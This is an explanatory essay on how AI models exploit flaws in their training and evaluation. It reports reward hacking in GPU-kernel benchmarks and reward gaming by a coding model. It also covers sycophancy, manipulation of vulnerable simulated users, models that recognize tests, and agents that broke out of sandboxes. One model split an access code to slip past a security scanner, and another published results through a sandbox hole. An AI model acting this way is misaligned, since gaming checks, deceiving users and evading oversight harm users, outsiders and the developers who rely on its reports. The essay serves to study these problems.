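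Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, found a different fault when they trained a language model by reinforcement learning to speed up 250 GPU programs. A GPU can work through several queues of instructions at once, but the benchmark's timer measured only the main queue. A program could therefore appear to finish early by putting its work in another queue. In the first version of the experiment, 82 of the 250 programs did this, and the measured average speed-up was 18 times.

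The timer recorded a speedup on a real chip, but the answer took as long to arrive as before. This is a scoring fault in the measuring equipment, like the aliasing that misled the Bell Labs experimenters about their oscillators. Li and colleagues corrected the timer so that it stopped only after every queue had finished.

They also found kernels that stored an answer and returned it when new input arrived at the same place in memory. The stored answer was usually wrong for the new input, but sometimes close enough to pass the check. These kernels relied on the test reusing its memory, much as some of JPL's circuits relied on charge that an earlier candidate had left on the chip.

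### How can engineers tell real speed from false speed?

After the corrections, the average speed-up fell from 18x to 3.12x. The median was 1.42x, so half of the kernels ran at least 42% faster, while a few very large gains pulled up the average. All but one of the 250 tasks ended with a kernel that gave correct answers, and 226 kernels were more than 1% faster than the original.

Li and colleagues had good reasons to trust these figures more. They compared each kernel's outputs with the original program's on 1,000 random inputs, compared with five in earlier work. During training, they timed each candidate for 30 minutes, alternating it with the original in random order because the program that runs second benefits from a warmed-up chip. If a speed-up exceeded threefold or was twice the previous best, they repeated the measurement on a second chip of the same type and accepted it only if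 the two results differed by less than 10%.

One of the large gains came from a program that multiplied a table of numbers by a second table with zeros everywhere off the diagonal. The new kernel skipped the multiplications by zero and ran 64 times faster. It gives users the same answer with far less work, so the gain also holds outside the test.

The kernels also worked on chips other than the A100, the model on which the search had tested them:

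| GPU | Mean speed-up | Median speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| A100, used in the search | 3.12 | 1.42 |
| H100 | 3.85 | 1.32 |
| L40 | 3.13 | 1.31 |
| RTX 3090 | 2.51 | 1.18 |
| H20 | 2.38 | 1.34 |

The medians fell a little on every other chip, which suggests that the search had fitted some kernels to the A100. But the kernels kept much more of their performance than Whitley and colleagues' evolved oscillator did, probably because of the digital abstraction. A kernel's speed can depend on the physical details of one chip model, but its output hardly ever does.

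Engineers can also compare a claimed speed with what the chip could possibly achieve. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark, calculate a minimum time for each task:

minimum time = the larger of (operations / operations per second) and (bytes moved / bytes per second)

If a task needs a trillion operations and the chip can do a thousand trillion a second, the operations take at least 1 millisecond. If the task also moves 4 gigabytes and the memory can supply 8,000 gigabytes a second, the movement takes at least 0.5 milliseconds. The minimum for the task is the longer of the two times, 1 millisecond, so a kernel that appears to finish in 0.2 milliseconds has probably caused a false timer reading.

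Lin and colleagues inspect any result below the minimum. When they ran their own AI optimizer on the benchmark, their checks flagged 14.5% of its submissions for reward hacking. They also found almost no relation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and how close it came to the chip's limit, since a kernel can be ten times faster than the original because the original was slow.

The calculated minimum can't catch a false result that is slow enough to be plausible. It can also raise a false alarm, because it is based on the sizes of the tables and not the numbers in them. For example, the kernel that skipped the zeros might beat a minimum that counted every multiplication. Someone then has to read the code, and Lin and colleagues have people review any kernel they consider adopting as a new baseline.

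### Why weak models cheat too

Less capable agents can also cheat. *Kevin* (2025), another project that trained language models to write kernels, found frequent cheating in its smaller models. They often copied the original program or called it from inside their own, which passed the correctness test without making anything faster.

The training method made this worse. It compares each attempt with others at the same task:

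adjusted reward = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If seven genuine attempts out of eight fail and score 0, and the eighth copies the original and scores 0.3, the copy's score is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. A score of 0.01 would be just as far above the average in standard deviations, because the formula depends only on relative scores. Training therefore strongly encourages copying whenever the model can't yet solve the task. Starting with a stronger model reduced this problem, but stronger models also learned to do less work by combining the simple steps of a program and leaving the computationally heavy ones unchanged.

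The wider evidence is mixed. Rogero cites two comparisons in which more capable models generally cheated more, though each had one company's models as an exception, and a third in which more capable models cheated less. A model that does not cheat on ordinary tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. This fits what happened in *Kevin* and suggests that cheating depends on how far a task exceeds the model's ability.

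### Where the comparison with circuits breaks down

A circuit gets information about its evaluator only through physical effects. Thompson's search could only find useful quirks by chance and build on them over thousands of generations. An AI agent can read the test code, work out how the score depends on it, and write an exploit on the first attempt. Rogero cites a benchmark in which the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published benchmark it was taking and then looked for the encrypted answers. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen.

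The earlier selection calculation therefore underestimates the risk from agents. It assumed that each candidate's error was random, so a search needed many candidates to find a large error. An agent that understands the evaluator can find the largest error directly.

This also lets agents look for a way around a repair during the same task. Rogero describes coding agents that tried other commands after their developers blocked certain connections to GitHub, a site that stores programmers' code. By contrast, when physicists ruled out overlapping carbon atoms, William Punch's algorithm needed a new search to find its next impossible arrangement.

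Unlike a circuit that exploits radio waves, an agent can be told not to cheat, but such instructions have helped less than one might hope. In a 2025 experiment that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the ordinary instructions. The rate was still 80% after a request not to cheat, 70% after a request not to reward hack, and 95% after a request to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. The smaller differences between these rates may be due to chance.

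An agent may also apply what it learned in one test to another. A circuit that evolved to receive radio waves is no more likely to exploit an oscilloscope as a result. In 2025, Anthropic studied whether AI models differ in this respect, using reinforcement learning in environments from its own production training. According to Rogero, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

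*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate experiment. Misaligned behaviour rose clearly only in training runs where the model started to reward hack. Runs in which the model finds exploits may differ in some other way, so this comparison does not prove that hacking caused the other misbehaviour. But the misbehaviour also stayed low when the developers' prompts presented hacking as acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. This suggests that hacking leads to other misbehaviour partly because the model is learning to break instructions, which it is not doing when it has permission to hack.

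Inoculation prompting does not repair the evaluator, and the model still learns the exploit. Researchers also have a limited understanding of why it works. In *Shallow Beliefs*, training a model on artificial documents made it much more likely to say that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, but did not protect it the way inoculation prompts had.

Many AI models write out their plan to cheat before carrying it out, which helps engineers see how the exploit works. Thompson and Layzell had no such text to read, and they never found out how the tone discriminator measured time. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can also reveal faults in the evaluator that nobody had noticed. But if developers also penalize the model for what it writes, it can learn to hide its reasoning and continue cheating.

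### When agents reached real systems

A sandbox is an abstraction. Its designers think of it as a closed box, but it runs on computers that share storage, software and network connections with other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and into several other outside systems. Rogero says they were apparently trying to cheat on the test. METR investigated the incident and reported in August that the agents' main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked.

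OpenAI's agents had already been coordinating through one of the company's internal systems for more than two months. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. The company closed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the agents had found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero argues that training during this period reinforced cooperation in finding exploits. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

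These incidents resemble hardware exploitation more than simulator exploitation, because the agents used real systems that nobody had counted as part of the test, just as Layzell's circuits had used his oscilloscope. But his evolved radio did not affect the computers whose signals it received, and a circuit that relies on its laboratory surroundings causes trouble only if someone tries to use it elsewhere. An agent that gets out of a sandbox can harm other people during the test.

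Developers could cut the connection to real networks completely, which is clearly safer for dangerous tests. They would then have to imitate everything the agent needs from outside, such as websites, software libraries and other users. A more isolated sandbox therefore relies more on simulation and gives the agent more chances to learn something that is true only in the simulation.

In August OpenAI announced it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after another incident during training.

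## Does training or testing in deployment avoid the problem?

Training a model on what real users do with it is a form of intrinsic evaluation, because the score comes from the setting where the model is used. Nobody has to imitate the user, so the model can't exploit errors in the imitation. It can still raise its score in ways that don't help the user, and these can now include exploiting real people.

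Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly in deployment. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Cursor therefore gives customers the current version of Composer and converts their reactions into rewards. Each update uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Cursor then tests the new version to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

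Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. Composer's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, and the first two measures are indirect. For example, an edit can stay in the code because it is good or because nobody has looked at it closely.

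### How Composer exploited its rewards

Composer works by making tool calls, such as a command to read a file. At first Cursor discarded any attempt with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. An attempt with valid calls then earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded one earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

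Composer also learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because it lost no points for code it didn't write. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and edit. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward formula.

Both were scoring faults, and having real users did not prevent them. Jackson and colleagues say that exploits are a bigger risk in this kind of training but are more likely to be caught, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. They add, correctly, that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but in both cases it did not. Users can also complain only about faults they notice. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but a security hole may take months to become apparent.

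Like the Q\*bert player's trick, an exploit learned in real use leaves no reality gap. Answers that get good ratings by flattering the user will keep getting them after training, so comparing scores during and after training would not reveal the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please users too much *sycophancy*.

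OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, the ratings probably strengthened the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

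The update looked good on standard evaluations before release, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

The A/B test ran on real users in deployment but still missed the fault. It recorded thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, so flattery could improve the test result just as it had improved the training reward. Because the test and the reward shared this error, a larger A/B test would only have increased confidence in the wrong result.

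OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. These changes fixed the software but could not undo decisions users had made on the model's advice in the meantime.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with answers that please at first and disappoint later, but it makes learning much slower, since a signal that takes three months to arrive can guide only four rounds of training a year. OpenAI also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour such as deception, even when the A/B results look good.

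### Simulated users who were easy to manipulate

Six months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how much further this kind of training might go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards its well-rated answers and away from its badly rated ones, then used the new version for the next round.

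Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that users couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or become violent.

At first all the simulated users rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers then made most users independent-minded and only a few gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in their conversations.

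Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and give 1 point for encouragement and 0 for honest advice, while everyone else does the opposite. A model that is always honest averages 0.98, one that always encourages averages 0.02, and one that encourages only the vulnerable users and is honest with everyone else averages 1. Targeting is the best strategy, but it raises the average by only 0.02 over constant honesty, so a developer who watches the average will hardly notice it. The harm did not show up in standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity either, where the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

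Two remedies had disappointing results. Mixing in safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the scores on those standard tests. Having a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination.

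The researchers also let the model write private reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being. An engineer checking the reasoning would usually not have found an open plan to cheat, like those coding agents often write.

These experiments were themselves simulations in which language models played the users, and the model may have learned to manipulate those language models, which could be easier than manipulating people. Williams and colleagues admit that one setting was unrealistic because its users had a good experience whenever they took the harmful action. They did not test real users because of cost and ethics, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with real people and lower stakes.

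The GPT-4o update later provided evidence from real use that ratings can favour agreeable answers. Neither OpenAI's account nor Cursor's describes a model that singled out vulnerable people, so the evidence for that part of the result still comes from simulated users.

### Models that can tell when they are being tested

The alternative is to keep models in tests until they behave well, but that behaviour may not carry over to deployment if the model can tell when it is being tested. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that Composer can sometimes tell whether its environment is fake and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

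Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real conversations but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests. Developers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests, however many they run. Tests can also overestimate the misbehaviour rate, since a model may behave worse when it believes it is in a test and its actions have no consequences.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real conversations. They gave 12 models 746 records and asked which kind each was. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest commercial model from each of three developers did better than that developer's older ones.

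Every model Li and colleagues examined judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use, so a model's score in the comparison depended partly on which model had written the examples. They partly corrected for this. They also asked the models about testing directly, which measures whether a model can recognize a test but not whether it thinks about the question unprompted.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied the unprompted reasoning of OpenAI's o3 during a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to make the model more capable and came before any safety training. Over this stretch, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. In a follow-up that OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya found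 that the model also reasoned more about graders, rewards and oversight in general, in both capability and alignment tests. They call this *metagaming* and suspect that training selects for it because it helps a model earn rewards.

Safety training had mixed effects on o3. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test for deliberate underperformance, metagaming more than doubled and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even the large improvement is hard to interpret, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about the grader or only stopped writing about it.

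Developers report similar figures in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. According to Li and colleagues, the card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, reports that the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. The tests differ from those given to o3, so the figures cannot show which model was more aware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a later case, from a 2026 Anthropic document, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model mentioned testing so often that the results would have been unreliable.

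Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In o3, this awareness affected how often the model misbehaved. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. The paper also describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. This method is promising for developers, but outside testers often have no access to a model's internals.

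### Tests built from real conversations

Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the 2024 experiments, later worked with a team at OpenAI on a more realistic test, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a real conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for misbehaviour. Because the users' messages are real and typical, the team can use the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release.

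The team tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. In these tests, the models showed signs of thinking they were being tested about as rarely as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. In 13 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with 7 times for forecasts from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

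Its forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were closer to the real rates than an assumption of no change for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. The largest error was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, particularly in the tools that models use. The tests now used real user messages, but the tools were still simulated. The team estimates that with a perfect copy of the environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

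The test also stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model or how a long conversation would develop. The forecasts covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations and left out business customers and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Someone still has to decide what counts as misbehaviour. The method might have exposed GPT-4o's flattery before release, but only if a reviewer had treated flattery as a fault.

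### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can also let a small group use a new model for real work before everyone else. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. When some OpenAI employees used it, it misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. In one case, a security scanner blocked the model's access code. The model split the code into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so that the whole code never passed through the scanner.

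OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

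But one of the incidents had already affected outsiders. During an internal evaluation, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. It had been told to report results only on the company's messaging system, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and published the method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cited it. This leak was harmless and even useful, but OpenAI couldn't take it back.

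Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* argues that internal use is not a safe stage, because models can harm outsiders before public release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this to an aeroplane on a test flight crashing onto people on the ground.

OpenAI has since changed the order in which it relies on different protections. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages (research, internal use and public release), with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During training, models have no live internet access, and OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use a model for work, it needs wider access, so more depends on the model's own good behaviour. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the post, adds that OpenAI can now stop the output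 of its research models within 35 seconds of an order. That would limit a long attack, but a model can publish a file in less than 35 seconds.

### Sandbox, staged release or continued learning?

The three approaches find different faults and put different people at risk:

| Approach | What it can detect | What harm it risks | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox first | Failures in situations the developers chose, including dangerous ones | Little, as long as the sandbox holds | Real users and tools, and behaviour that appears only outside tests |
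| Staged release | Failures that real work brings out in a small group | Harm to that group, and to outsiders the model can reach | Rare failures, slow harm, and users unlike the first group |
| Continued learning in use | Faults that users report or monitoring picks up, and changes in what users need | Harm to any user until someone notices | Effects that appear after the reward, and anything the quick checks on each version miss |

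Sandboxes are best for dangerous tests because engineers can reset them and repeat the same situation thousands of times. No company should test whether a model will attack a hospital's computers by giving it access to real ones. But a sandbox is not automatically safe, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so developers need reasons to believe that each one will contain the model.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to set out those reasons, based on safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI applies it earlier, to training, and says developers should have to document a safety argument before they continue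 any reinforcement learning of their most capable models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Under the guidelines, developers would remove exploitable tasks from the training data, test the sandbox by having models attack it, and keep records that nobody can alter. According to journalist 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team would write a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the argument. Each senior manager who reviews the case could then veto the training run. This should catch some mistakes, because people who did not build an evaluator are more likely to question its builders' assumptions. But the managers with the veto work for the company that wants to train the model.

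The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would also track how often models recognize that they are being tested, and halt training if the rate exceeds a set threshold. This check could miss test recognition if developers count only what a model writes, because the count will fall when the model stops mentioning tests, whether or not it still recognizes them. The guidelines reduce this risk by hiding the model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model with a sound safety case for training could still cause harm in use.

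No fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a staged release starts with a small group to limit the damage. But a small group can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations. If 500 employees each have 20 conversations a day for five days, they have about a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. A service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Few employees of an AI company are likely to depend on a chatbot for emotional support, so a trial among them could also miss the kind of targeting that Williams and Carroll found in 2024.

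Continued learning is the only one of the three that can follow users as their needs change. Cursor hopes to adapt Composer to particular organizations, which would be difficult in a sandbox because each has its own code and habits. This is risky because the model in the 2024 experiments found the vulnerable 2% in the same way, by learning what pleased particular users. Cursor has some protection because programmers will usually find out whether the code works. A chatbot that gives personal advice has no comparable check, so its developers have much less reason to let it learn from ratings every few hours.
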